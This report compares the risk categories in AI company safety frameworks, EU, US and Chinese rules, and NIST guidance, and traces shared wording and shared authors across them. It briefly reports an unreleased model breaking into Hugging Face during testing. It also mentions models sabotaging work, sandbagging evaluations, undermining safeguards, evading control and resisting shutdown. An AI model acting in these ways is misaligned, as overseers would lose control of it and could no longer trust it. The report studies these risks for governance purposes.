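Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all published new documents in 2026. OpenAI's is a separate framework for complying with laws in California and the European Union, and the company says its Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026).

| Document | Biological or CBRN weapons | Cyberattack | Automated AI research | Loss of control | Manipulation |
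|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's legal framework, May 2026 | Yes | Yes | Under loss of control | Yes | Yes, exploratory |
| Google DeepMind's framework, April 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes, merged with misalignment | Yes | Yes, exploratory |
| Anthropic's policy, July 2026 | Yes, chemical and biological | No threshold | Yes | Yes | No |

With these versions in place of the older ones, five companies cover loss of control instead of three, and three cover manipulation instead of two. Anthropic's entry on loss of control concerns AI systems that could sabotage important work, such as training their successors.

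Cyberattack is the only category that the frameworks seem to cover less than before, but the decline is smaller than it looks. METR counted it for Anthropic in 2025, although Anthropic's policy at the time only promised to investigate the risk. Anthropic also has a legal compliance framework that covers cyberattacks, so counting OpenAI's legal framework but not Anthropic's would make the two companies appear to disagree when they don't.

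OpenAI's main list may change again soon. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company announced on August 18, 2026, that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. According to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company said it was doing so because Astra might have reached the Critical threshold and another unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face during testing. Most of the framework dated from December 2023, and OpenAI said it no longer fitted the systems the company was building.

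### Three decisions about manipulation

In 2025, the three companies with the oldest frameworks made different decisions about persuasion. OpenAI had tracked this risk since 2023 and set its Critical threshold at a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. It removed the category in April 2025. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company would handle persuasion in other ways, including rules for model behavior, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, described the change as OpenAI no longer seeing mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. That is true of the framework, but OpenAI did not deny that the risk existed.

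Five months later, Google DeepMind added "harmful manipulation" to its framework. It was concerned about people misusing models to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). The company told Axios that it had developed new tests for this, some with human participants.

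Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) recognised that highly persuasive models could be dangerous but left persuasion out of its commitments because the company did not think the capability was well enough understood. Anthropic's 2026 policy still has no threshold for persuasion.

These decisions probably reflect different rules for what belongs in a framework more than different beliefs about the danger. OpenAI left propaganda off its list because it tracks a risk only if the harm would be immediate or impossible to undo, and propaganda usually works slowly. Google DeepMind also thinks that manipulation does harm relatively slowly, and that society can defend itself against it. But it had already put manipulation on its list, and used this judgement only to lower the level of security it required for the model's weights.

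OpenAI's legal framework of May 2026 does include harmful manipulation, which is one of four risks specified in the European Union's code of practice for AI developers and a category OpenAI now shares with Google DeepMind. But OpenAI's approach to the risk has hardly changed. The framework defines three levels of risk for each of the other categories and none for manipulation, and OpenAI still believes that monitoring models after release may work better than testing them beforehand.

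The two companies also share some wording. In April 2026, Google DeepMind described its threshold for manipulation as exploratory, "subject to further research, and may be substantially changed over time". Six weeks later, OpenAI described its own approach as exploratory and used the same eleven words, without the comma. Google DeepMind had also called the research "nascent", and OpenAI wrote of the subject's "nascency". The wording is so close that OpenAI probably adapted the passage from Google DeepMind, unless both took it from an earlier document.

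METR's template is another possible source for the categories, though not necessarily for that sentence. This example framework (METR, 2025) covers cyber offence, CBRN, loss of control and harmful manipulation, the same four categories that OpenAI used the following year. The European code also specifies these risks, so OpenAI could have produced the same list without seeing the template.

### Cohere and NVIDIA

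Cohere, a Canadian company that sells language models to businesses, has the most unusual list. It covers malicious uses, such as malware and child sexual exploitation, and harmful outputs, such as insecure code and illegally discriminatory results. Biological weapons do not appear in METR's summary. NVIDIA, which makes most of the chips used for AI, includes cyberattacks, CBRN, manipulation and large-scale unlawful discrimination. It also varies its categories according to a model's capabilities, purpose and autonomy.

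METR notes that both companies emphasise risks in particular areas of use and do not focus only on catastrophes. This makes sense for a supplier like Cohere, because a bank that uses a language model to assess loan applications has more reason to worry about discrimination than about the model's capabilities in virology.

The usual format, which sets capability thresholds, excludes some risks. Neither of the two companies sets such thresholds, and discrimination would be difficult to fit into a framework that did. A model can treat job applicants unfairly without being very capable, and a weak model may do it more often than a strong one. Weapons and cyberattacks fit thresholds much better because a model has to reach a certain level of skill before it adds much to the danger.

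This may explain a large difference between company frameworks and the rest of the literature. Unfair discrimination is the most common subdomain in the MIT Repository, but only two of the twelve frameworks mention it. If the companies were simply copying the most popular categories, most of their lists would include discrimination. They seem to have borrowed from each other or selected risks that suit the format.

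### How companies explain their choices

OpenAI gives the most explicit account. Since 2025 it has tracked a capability only if the risk meets five criteria:

- It is plausible.
- OpenAI can measure it.
- The harm would be severe.
- The risk is "net new", meaning that it adds to the dangers that already exist.
- The harm would be immediate or irreversible.

Three areas met all five criteria: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI put five other areas in a separate group for research because they could cause severe harm but did not yet meet all the criteria. These include models that deliberately underperform on tests, models that undermine safeguards, and nuclear and radiological risks. A risk may therefore be missing from the main list because nobody has a good test for it yet.

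Google DeepMind is less specific. It considered a wide range of risks, drawing on its own risk taxonomies, its staff's expertise and outside research, and selected the areas where, "based on early research", it thought serious harm was most likely to arise from future models. For each area, it identifies the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and defines the smallest set of capabilities a model would need to follow them. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a GovAI staff member, welcomes several changes in the 2026 version but argues that the company could better justify its thresholds.

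Anthropic is worried about AI that automates research in any field where rapid progress could threaten international security, such as energy, robotics or weapons. For now it tests only for automated AI research, which it says is partly because this is easier to assess. It also says that faster AI research could bring on all the other dangers sooner.

A risk that is easy to test for may become harder to test for. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed the threshold for automated AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like. It now publishes reports on the risk of its models sabotaging its work, so that it does not rely on those judgements alone.

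Other companies give shorter explanations. Meta starts from catastrophic outcomes and asks how far AI would "uniquely enable" someone to bring them about. Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, wrote that its current understanding suggested at least four threats. G42 calls its two categories an initial list. None of these explanations lists the risks the company considered and rejected.

Companies have good reasons to keep their lists short. Each category requires experts, tests and safeguards, and some safeguards require a lot of resources. OpenAI's new monitoring system, for example, adds about 20% to the computing power needed for the company's most capable training runs, according to Constantin. A company that tried to do all this for every harm would probably do it badly. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also point out that they deal with other risks through separate policies, so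 a risk's absence from a framework does not mean the company ignores it.

Irreversible harms also need attention in advance. If a chatbot gives bad financial advice, the company can correct it after the first complaints, but if a model helps cause a pandemic, a correction may come too late. This justifies giving priority to severe risks. It is a weaker reason to require that a risk be measurable, since a danger nobody can measure may be just as severe.

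### Risks that nobody has listed

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) grades the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria. The researchers, from the non-profit SaferAI, adapted the criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54%.

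Most companies scored near zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks. Stelling and colleagues found that the frameworks focus on categories chosen in advance, such as CBRN and cyberattacks, and do not define a process for detecting new threats. One such process is open-ended red teaming, in which experts probe a model for dangerous behaviour without a fixed list of what to look for.

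The grades measure what companies have promised in writing, which may differ from what they do. A company might search carefully for new risks without mentioning it in its framework. Scoring also required judgement, and the criteria came from a model of risk management that SaferAI had helped develop. Cohere's low score is therefore weak evidence about whether its categories suit its customers. But small differences in grading would not change the finding on unknown risks, because most companies scored close to zero.

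OpenAI's first framework, in December 2023, had made a search for "unknown unknowns" one of its five main elements. The criteria it adopted in 2025 favor known risks, since a company cannot measure a risk before someone has thought of it. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, objects that the revised framework applies only to specific, named and measurable risks. OpenAI's research group of risks partly answers this objection, because the company can list a newly suspected danger there before a test for it exists, but the group does not help to find new dangers.

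Google DeepMind's 2026 framework commits the company to keep assessing whether there are other areas of severe risk. It does not specify who will do this, how often, or what evidence would be enough to add an area. The company also plans to learn from incidents after releasing a model, but it describes these as incidents related to the risk areas it has already chosen. A serious failure of another kind could occur without prompting anyone to revise the list.

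## How laws and official standards fix the categories

In July 2023, two months before Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, seven AI companies promised the US government that they would test their most powerful models for dangers. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists the areas that needed the most attention: weapons, cyberattacks, models that use tools or control physical systems, models that copy themselves, and societal risks such as bias. The promises were voluntary, and the companies intended to keep them until regulations covered substantially the same issues.

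Five more official texts have since included weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. On October 30, 2023, the G7 group of large democracies published the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, and President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110*. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI followed in July 2025, with its severe risks set out in the *Safety & Security Chapter*. *California Senate Bill 53* (SB 53) was enacted in September 2025. New York's RAISE Act took its final form in March 2026 through *An Act to amend the general business law*.

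| Text | Weapons | Cyberattack | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Biological, chemical and radiological; systems that "lower barriers to entry" | Help with "vulnerability discovery, exploitation, or operational use" | Models that "self-replicate" |
| G7 Hiroshima code, October 2023 | Adds nuclear; same phrase about barriers | Same three stages of attack | "Self-replicating", or training other models |
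| US executive order, October 2023 (revoked January 2025) | CBRN; lowering the barrier for "non-experts" | "Automated vulnerability discovery and exploitation" | "Evasion of human control or oversight" by deception |
| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | CBRN; "lowering the barriers to entry" for malicious actors | "Automated vulnerability discovery" and other help with large-scale attacks | People unable to "direct, modify, or shut down a model" |
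| California SB 53, September 2025 | CBRN; "expert-level assistance" | A cyberattack by a model without meaningful human oversight | A model "evading the control" of its developer or user |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026 | Same as California | Same as California | Same as California |

### A missing comma

The G7 code follows the White House commitments almost word for word. The commitments refer to "weapons development, design, acquisition, or use". The G7 version omits the second comma and reads "development, design acquisition, or use". It also keeps a long aside about how hacking abilities can be useful for defence.

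This borrowing was open. The White House had promised to work with allies on an international code, and Inflection AI, one of the seven companies, wrote in *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* that the G7 code built on the July commitments.

The same passage then entered European law. The EU's AI Act of 2024 opens with recitals, which explain the law but impose no duties. Recital 110 lists risks that "international approaches have so far identified", and it has "design acquisition" without the comma. It also repeats the G7's warning about a chain reaction that could affect "an entire domain activity", a phrase so odd that two drafters are unlikely to have invented it separately. The White House text has the comma, so the recital almost certainly comes from the G7 code or a draft of it.

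One addition in the recital, "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", comes from a different source, the Bletchley Declaration. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, had signed that declaration at a summit in Britain in November 2023.

The US executive order shares fewer words with the commitments, but the same administration produced both. The order defined "dual-use foundation models" by the risks of weapons, cyberattack and evasion of control, and it required their developers to report their safety tests to the government. Discrimination appears often in the rest of the order but not in that definition.

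President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. A new order in June 2026 gave agencies some similar tasks, but it uses classified tests of cyber capabilities to determine which models it covers, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*. Weapons and evasion of control, which were part of the 2023 definition, therefore no longer help determine which models are covered. The revocation came on the first day of a new presidency, so it is poor evidence that either danger had become less serious.

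### A fixed list and an open search

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess "systemic risks", meaning large-scale risks specific to those models. The Code of Practice is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognised way to meet these legal duties. The experts who led the drafting assumed it would apply to between five and 15 companies.

A company that signs the Code must always assess four risks: CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. It must also search for others, in three steps:

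1. It compiles a list of possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code supplies examples, including discrimination, damage to the environment and concentration of power. The company also has to consider incidents and near misses.
2. It examines each risk. To count as systemic, a risk must be specific to highly capable models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale. Speed and irreversibility also matter.
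3. It decides which of the risks are systemic.

The company then writes scenarios for every risk it has identified, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It may release the model only if it judges the risks acceptable. For the four fixed risks, it must define measurable levels of danger based on the model's capabilities, including at least one level the model has not reached. For other risks, it can use different criteria if such levels are unsuitable. OpenAI's legal framework of May 2026 seems to conflict with this rule because it has no levels for manipulation.

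The European Commission justifies the four categories partly by citing "international approaches" and Recital 110. But the recital also mentions bias, privacy, disinformation and interference with critical infrastructure, so the four reflect a choice among its entries. Harmful manipulation, one of the four, does not appear in the recital under that name. It overlaps with disinformation but is broader, covering any strategic distortion of the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

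In March 2025, politicians who had worked on the AI Act objected to this choice in a letter to Henna Virkkunen, the responsible European commissioner. They wrote in *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025) that a draft of the Code would "narrow down a legal text that co-legislators agreed on". They worried about models that contribute to discrimination, help foreign powers interfere in elections or restrict freedom of information. The final Code does not add these to the four fixed risks, but it makes companies consider discrimination, democratic processes and freedom of expression in their wider search for risks.

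### What a company now has reason to list

Companies that sign the Code have to assess manipulation, which is otherwise optional and which ten of the twelve policies that METR compared omit. If most frameworks include manipulation in a year or two, the increase will mainly show that companies signed the Code, and will add very little to the evidence that models can manipulate people.

Companies have an incentive, however, not to identify a fifth risk. A company that identifies one must develop scenarios for it, test for it and estimate it, and may have to hold back a model. The company avoids this if it concludes that the risk is not systemic. Discrimination is easy to exclude this way, because a company can argue that discrimination is not specific to powerful models. The EU's AI Office, which receives the companies' assessments, could reject that argument.

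The open search could still improve how companies choose their categories. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades companies' safety practices, noted that neither Google DeepMind's 2025 framework nor xAI's had a formal method for identifying risk areas. The Code requires one. A company that searches seriously and publishes what it rejected would provide much better evidence than one that copies the four categories.

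California's law may also discourage long lists. A large developer must follow its own published framework and must not mislead the public about whether it does, so the state can enforce each commitment the developer adds. This may be part of why OpenAI and Anthropic keep separate documents for legal compliance.

### California's list becomes New York's

In SB 53, the California Legislature found that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" frameworks as best practice, but that not all developers reported enough. The law made frameworks compulsory for frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

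California's law requires these frameworks to address "catastrophic risk". A risk qualifies if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The law covers much smaller disasters than OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which starts at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

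In another respect, California's law is narrower than the texts it resembles. The White House, the G7 and the EU were concerned about models that help people attack computers, whereas California's definition covers only attacks that a model carries out largely by itself. If a criminal used a model to write malicious code and then launched the attack personally, the event would fit the EU's category but probably not California's, a difference that a table listing "cyberattack" for both would hide.

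The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) initially used a different definition. "Critical harm" meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused by either CBRN weapons or crimes that a model commits without meaningful human intervention.

Governor Kathy Hochul then reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Hochul and Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor, agreed on a compromise that replaced much of the original text. Hochul signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

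New York's final definition of catastrophic risk matches California's almost word for word. Compared with New York's original version, it halves the number of casualties required and adds evasion of control as a separate cause. But it narrows the crimes covered from any that require intent, recklessness or gross negligence to cyberattacks, murder, assault, extortion and theft. These changes came from bargaining over whose law to follow, not from new evidence about AI.

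New York's law borrows from California's even in its introduction, where the legislature praises AI for advances in "wildfire forecasting and prevention", a more natural example for California. The two laws should count as one source on the question of which risks are catastrophic.

### NIST's twelve risks

The 2023 executive order also gave NIST 270 days to write a companion to its AI Risk Management Framework for generative AI. NIST published it in July 2024 as AI 600-1. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Latest NIST Guidance Identifies Generative AI Risks and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies* (2024), a law firm's summary, explains that NIST chose risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. They are:

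- CBRN information or capabilities
- confabulation, or confident false output
- dangerous, violent or hateful content
- data privacy
- environmental impacts
- harmful bias and homogenization
- human-AI configuration, such as people relying too much on a system
- information integrity, which includes disinformation
- information security
- intellectual property
- obscene, degrading or abusive content
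- value chain and component integration, meaning problems with parts from outside suppliers

CBRN comes first because the list is alphabetical, so its position does not indicate its importance.

Like the other official texts, the NIST document has a weapons category, and it covers cyberattacks under information security. It has no entry for loss of control because in 2024 NIST limited the document to risks with some existing empirical evidence and left out speculative risks from future systems. NIST might apply the same rule differently today. Most of the other entries, such as confabulation and intellectual property, cover problems that arise in ordinary use but would rarely kill 50 people in one incident, which helps explain why the state laws have no equivalent.

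NIST and California also treat public information differently. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, NIST accepts that much information about CBRN weapons is already public, but warns that a language model could help people without scientific training to analyse and combine it. California excludes information that is available elsewhere "in a substantially similar form". A model that pieced together scattered facts might still count in California, though lawyers could argue about how similar the sources were.

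In its draft, NIST credited the twelve risks to its Generative AI Public Working Group, which it described as open and consensus-driven. NIST took its definition of generative AI from the executive order that commissioned the document. That order had already named weapons, so although the working group may have had its own reasons for including them, NIST's entry on weapons is at best a partly independent source.

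NIST still had AI 600-1 on its website in December 2025, eleven months after the order that called for it was revoked. An official category can stay in use because nobody withdraws it, even after the government that asked for it has left office.

### China's framework

China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and version 2.0 on September 15, 2025. Version 2.0 keeps the original structure but has more detailed risk categories and new principles for grading risks, according to *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* by SESEC, a project that follows Chinese standards for European organisations. Version 2.0 was still in use when China Briefing's *China's Draft Standard on AI Application Security Classification* discussed a related draft in 2026.

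The Chinese framework covers weapons, cyberattack and loss of control. It also covers the misuse of open-source models and still gives a lot of attention to the content of information, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out. Some of its categories, such as "cognitive" risks (AI's influence on what people believe), have no direct counterpart in the American laws.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* warned, under the heading of ethics, that AI might one day replicate itself and try to take control from humans. Version 2.0 made loss of control more prominent, though China Briefing describes it as an addition.

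The wording on weapons in version 1.0 is very close to that of the American executive order. The order describes models that make it easier for non-experts to "design, synthesize, acquire, or use" CBRN weapons. The English version of the Chinese framework also refers to non-experts and uses the same four verbs in the same order, although it replaces radiological weapons with missiles. Both texts then describe cyberattacks on a wide range of targets through automatic discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities. The ideas come in the same sequence, which would not be explained by a translator borrowing some of the English words. TC260 probably adapted the definition in the American order, which Biden had signed about ten months earlier.

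The framework does not credit the order. TC260 presented version 1.0 as a way to carry out China's own Global AI Governance Initiative, and it called for international cooperation and shared best practices. An official from China's national computer emergency centre said version 2.0 aligned with global trends in AI development, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. That remark is consistent with borrowing but too vague to identify a source.

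The categories are also moving towards firmer rules in China. According to China Briefing, a draft TC260 standard for classifying the security of AI applications mirrors the framework's risk categories, including physical safety, cognitive influence and ethical harm.

### Agreement between rivals

Rival governments have less reason to defer to each other than allies do. They have separate intelligence services and different political aims, and each probably wants to expose the other's mistakes. If they reach the same conclusion separately, their errors should be less correlated than those of the G7 and one of its members.

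The earlier formula for dependent sources can show how much this could matter, using invented correlations. If the errors in the six texts in the table above had a correlation of 0.8, the texts would together be worth about 1.2 independent sources. Two rival governments whose errors had a correlation of only 0.2 would be worth about 1.7, so they could provide better evidence than six texts from one network.

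The American and Chinese texts do not fit this ideal well. Their shared wording on weapons suggests that one copied the other. A government may also adopt a rival's categories to gain influence over international rules, or because its experts read the same research. China had signed the Bletchley Declaration ten months before TC260 published its framework, so Chinese experts had already encountered the idea of losing control of AI in diplomacy as well as in science. Rivalry can also create shared errors if each country fears a weapon mainly because the other seems to take it seriously.

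TC260's later treatment of loss of control is more informative than the original match. In September 2025, the committee gave the category more prominence, even though Washington had revoked the order and the committee no longer needed to keep up with it. This is modest evidence that Chinese experts found the category useful for their own reasons, although they could also have been responding to the EU's Code, which came out two months earlier.

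Chinese companies might provide a separate check, but the Future of Life Institute found no public safety framework from DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud, the three it examined. Test results would be more helpful than another matching list. If Chinese and American laboratories tested different models with their own methods and both found that the models resisted being shut down, copied wording would not easily explain the agreement.

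### The case for and against common categories

Companies benefit from shared legal definitions because they can prepare one assessment for several regulators. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says that the closer match with California's law could make it easier for large developers to comply in both states. Both laws allow officials to accept a report made under an equivalent federal rule, which would spare a company from reporting the same incident several times.

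Common categories also benefit the public. California and New York define a "critical safety incident" in the same way, so researchers could compare the two states' reports if they avoid counting one incident twice. The deadlines differ, though, since New York requires a report within 72 hours and California usually allows 15 days. A common list also stops a company from gaining an advantage by ignoring an awkward risk that its competitors pay to assess.

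Common definitions are hard to achieve even within one legal system. The EU relies on technical standards to fill in the details of the AI Act, but Golpayegani and colleagues warn that the terms in these standards may not fully match those in the Act. Anyone who builds a reporting system from the standards may therefore have to translate some categories back into the Act's terms.

The main objection is that a law can make a provisional judgement permanent. In 2023 the White House called the testing of AI models "an open area of scientific inquiry". Recital 110 refers to the risks that international approaches had identified "so far". The Code's drafters then required every company that signs to address four risks. The evidence for some of these risks has grown since, but companies would have the same duty if it hadn't.

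Fixed categories can also limit the evidence governments collect. Suppose a frontier model running a chemical plant makes a mistake that causes an explosion and kills 60 people. The model did not help make a weapon, commit murder or evade anyone's control, so the accident would probably fall outside California's definition of catastrophic risk. Other laws would require somebody to report the explosion, but the AI developer might not have to report it as a critical safety incident. The state's annual summary could then omit the kind of event that would justify a new category.

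How easily a list can change depends on who reviews it. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates each year to the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but it is not required to review the definition of catastrophic risk. New York's new AI office can recommend changes to any part of the RAISE Act in annual reports from 2028. In both states, changing the list of catastrophic risks would still require new legislation.

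The EU's Code is more flexible, because companies must look for risks beyond the four, run open-ended tests that might reveal unexpected behaviour, and review their frameworks at least once a year after releasing a model. The Code's chairs recommended reviewing it about every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. But they warned that the AI Office was so busy with urgent deadlines that nobody there was assigned to track new developments at the frontier.

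The EU's flexibility matters elsewhere because the Code could shape what governments around the world expect of frontier developers, as CSET suggested in July 2025. California already requires large developers to explain how they incorporate international standards into their frameworks. If the EU's four risks become such a standard, they could return to the United States as an international consensus, although three of them were already in the executive order that the US government revoked.

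## The people who write several of the lists

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired one of the groups that drafted the safety chapter of the EU's Code. He also chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-wrote the 2023 paper whose list of nine dangerous capabilities resembles the categories in company frameworks. Any agreement among the three documents may be partly due to their shared author.

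### Names in common

The table below counts the people named on six documents. The count for the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) includes the chair, writers and advisers, but not the secretariat, government nominees or outside reviewers. The count for the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* includes the nine chairs and vice-chairs on the title page of the safety chapter.

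*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) has 21 authors, and *The AI Risk Repository* has ten. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) has 188. It is a Delphi study, in which experts give ratings anonymously and can revise them after seeing other experts' reasons. For OWASP's 2026 list, the table counts only the two project leads named by Cyber Security News, Steve Wilson and Rock Lambros.

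| Document | People counted | Shared with EU Code | Shared with Shevlane paper | Shared with MIT Repository | Shared with MIT Delphi study | Shared with OWASP list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Report | 60 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| EU Code, safety chapter | 9 | – | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Shevlane paper | 21 | – | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MIT Repository | 10 | – | – | – | 6 | 0 |
| MIT Delphi study | 188 | – | – | – | – | 0 |
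| OWASP list | 2 | – | – | – | – | – |

Sixteen people appear on at least two of the documents, but only Bengio and Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, appear on three. The zeros for OWASP are weak evidence that different people wrote its list, because the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) credits hundreds of experts with contributing to it.

The Safety Report and the EU Code both list Bengio, Daniel Privitera and Marietje Schaake. Together they have 60 + 9 − 3 = 66 different names. Their Jaccard index, which measures overlap by dividing the number of shared names by the number of different names, is 3/66, or about 0.05.

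The index is always low when one document has many more names than the other. Even if all nine people who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had worked on the Safety Report, it would be only 9/60, or 0.15. The share of the shorter list that also appears on the longer one is more informative here. A third of the nine worked on the Safety Report, and six of the Repository's ten authors worked on the Delphi study.

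The results also depend on whom the table counts. Schaake was one of the Safety Report's 24 senior advisers, who reviewed the report but did not write it. Without the advisers, the report's overlap with the Code falls from three people to two. If the table included informal reviewers, the report's overlap with the Shevlane paper would rise from one person to five, because Markus Anderljung, Allan Dafoe, Ben Garfinkel and Jess Whittlestone reviewed the report.

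### What five of them did

Bengio has the most senior roles. As chair of the Safety Report, he has ultimate responsibility for its content, although the writing team decides together what to include.

Privitera, of the KIRA Center in Berlin, was a vice-chair in Bengio's working group on the Code. Privitera was also lead writer of the Safety Report's 2024 interim edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (Mindermann, Privitera and colleagues, 2024), and later a special adviser to Bengio on the 2026 edition.

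Marta Ziosi was a vice-chair of a different working group on the Code and is an author of the Delphi study. Saeri and colleagues credit Ziosi and everyone else outside their core team of five with taking part in the investigation and reviewing the text, but not with designing the study.

Casper co-wrote the Repository and the Delphi study, and belonged to the Safety Report's writing group in 2024 and 2026. Risto Uuk, who worked for the Future of Life Institute and the university KU Leuven, is named only on the Repository.

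### Influence and opportunity

Someone who worked on two documents could have carried a category from one to the other. Showing that this happened requires further evidence, such as a statement by that person, a draft with tracked changes, or a distinctive phrase that appears in both documents.

Saeri and colleagues state that they took the Delphi study's 24 risks from the Repository, and all five members of the study's core team are Repository authors. The study's 272 experts rated a list they had been given. Their ratings are new evidence about how serious each risk is, but the match between the two sets of categories is not new evidence for the categories themselves.

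Categories can also pass between documents with no authors in common. Nobody worked on both the Shevlane paper and *The AI Risk Repository*, but the Repository's entry on dangerous capabilities names eight of the paper's nine, including the unusual "political strategy" and omitting only long-horizon planning. The Repository's team almost certainly took the description from the paper or from something based on it, as one would expect of a project that collects published lists. The Delphi study repeats the description.

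Bengio and Privitera had more opportunity to carry categories between the Safety Report and the EU Code, but there is less evidence that either did. All four risks that the Code requires companies to assess have a counterpart in the 2026 report, although the report covers only the biological and chemical weapons in CBRN. Bengio and colleagues explain their focus by citing the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, which mentions misuse, control and cybersecurity and also influenced the wording of the AI Act. The categories in both documents could therefore have come from the declaration without a shared author.

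The lists also differ despite their shared authors. The Safety Report has sections on unreliable AI systems, effects on jobs and threats to human autonomy, none of which is among the Code's four fixed risks.

### Consultation

Experts can influence a list without writing it. Thirteen people wrote the whole Code, including its chapters on transparency and copyright, with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the IDPC's *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a notice from Malta's data protection regulator. AI companies had better access than most stakeholders because the European Commission invited them to separate workshops with the chairs and vice-chairs in each round of drafting.

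The Safety Report also consulted companies. Its 18 industry reviewers include eight of the twelve companies with safety frameworks: Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and OpenAI. They could suggest their own categories, and the report's writers decided which to accept. Another reviewer was Harmony Intelligence, a company that employed two of the Repository's authors. The table doesn't show this link because it compares people, not employers.

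Governments were also involved in both projects. The European AI Office appointed the Code's chairs (European Commission, *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*, 2024). Juha Heikkilä, an official at the office, was the EU's member of the panel that advised on the 2025 Safety Report (Bengio, *International AI Safety Report*, 2025).

### Staff moves

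People who change jobs may take their way of sorting risks with them. Paul Christiano co-wrote the Shevlane paper while at the Alignment Research Center, advised on the interim Safety Report, and then joined the US government's AI Safety Institute. Pascale Fung, another adviser on the interim report, moved to Meta.

The leaders of the Code's safety chapter wrote that Britain's AI Security Institute had recruited technical experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their statement appears in Zacherl (2025), on *Code of Practice*, a website that one of the vice-chairs runs. The institute also supplies nine members of the Safety Report's secretariat. Companies' risk categories could reach an international report this way, but there is no evidence that any of the nine came from a company or proposed a category.

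Dafoe's move to Google DeepMind is a better example, since it probably explains why the company's 2025 paper has a category for structural risks.

### The Frontier Model Forum

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) has a 14-member steering committee. Its members include Bengio and Chris Meserole, who represents the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build the most capable AI models. Casper is one of the document's three lead writers.

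An industry body can spread categories efficiently because its members can agree on a common position and send one person to argue for it. If several companies and an international document then use the same category, they may look like separate sources even though the category came from one discussion. Meserole's place on the committee gives the Forum this opportunity, but it doesn't show that the Forum changed the document.

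The committee also connects American and European experts with Chinese ones. Its members include Brian Tse of Concordia AI and Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Lab, the two organisations behind a Chinese risk list published in 2025. A more relevant link to that list is Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, who was in the Safety Report's writing group when the interim edition came out in 2024. Ng could have brought the report's categories to Concordia AI, or Concordia AI's categories to the report, but it is not known whether Ng worked on the Chinese list. These links make the Chinese list a less independent check on the Safety Report than its origin suggests.

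### Funding

Funders can influence a list by choosing which projects to support, even if they never comment on a draft. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the Delphi study and reviewed its design. Saeri and colleagues say the bank did not influence how they collected, analysed, interpreted or reported the data.

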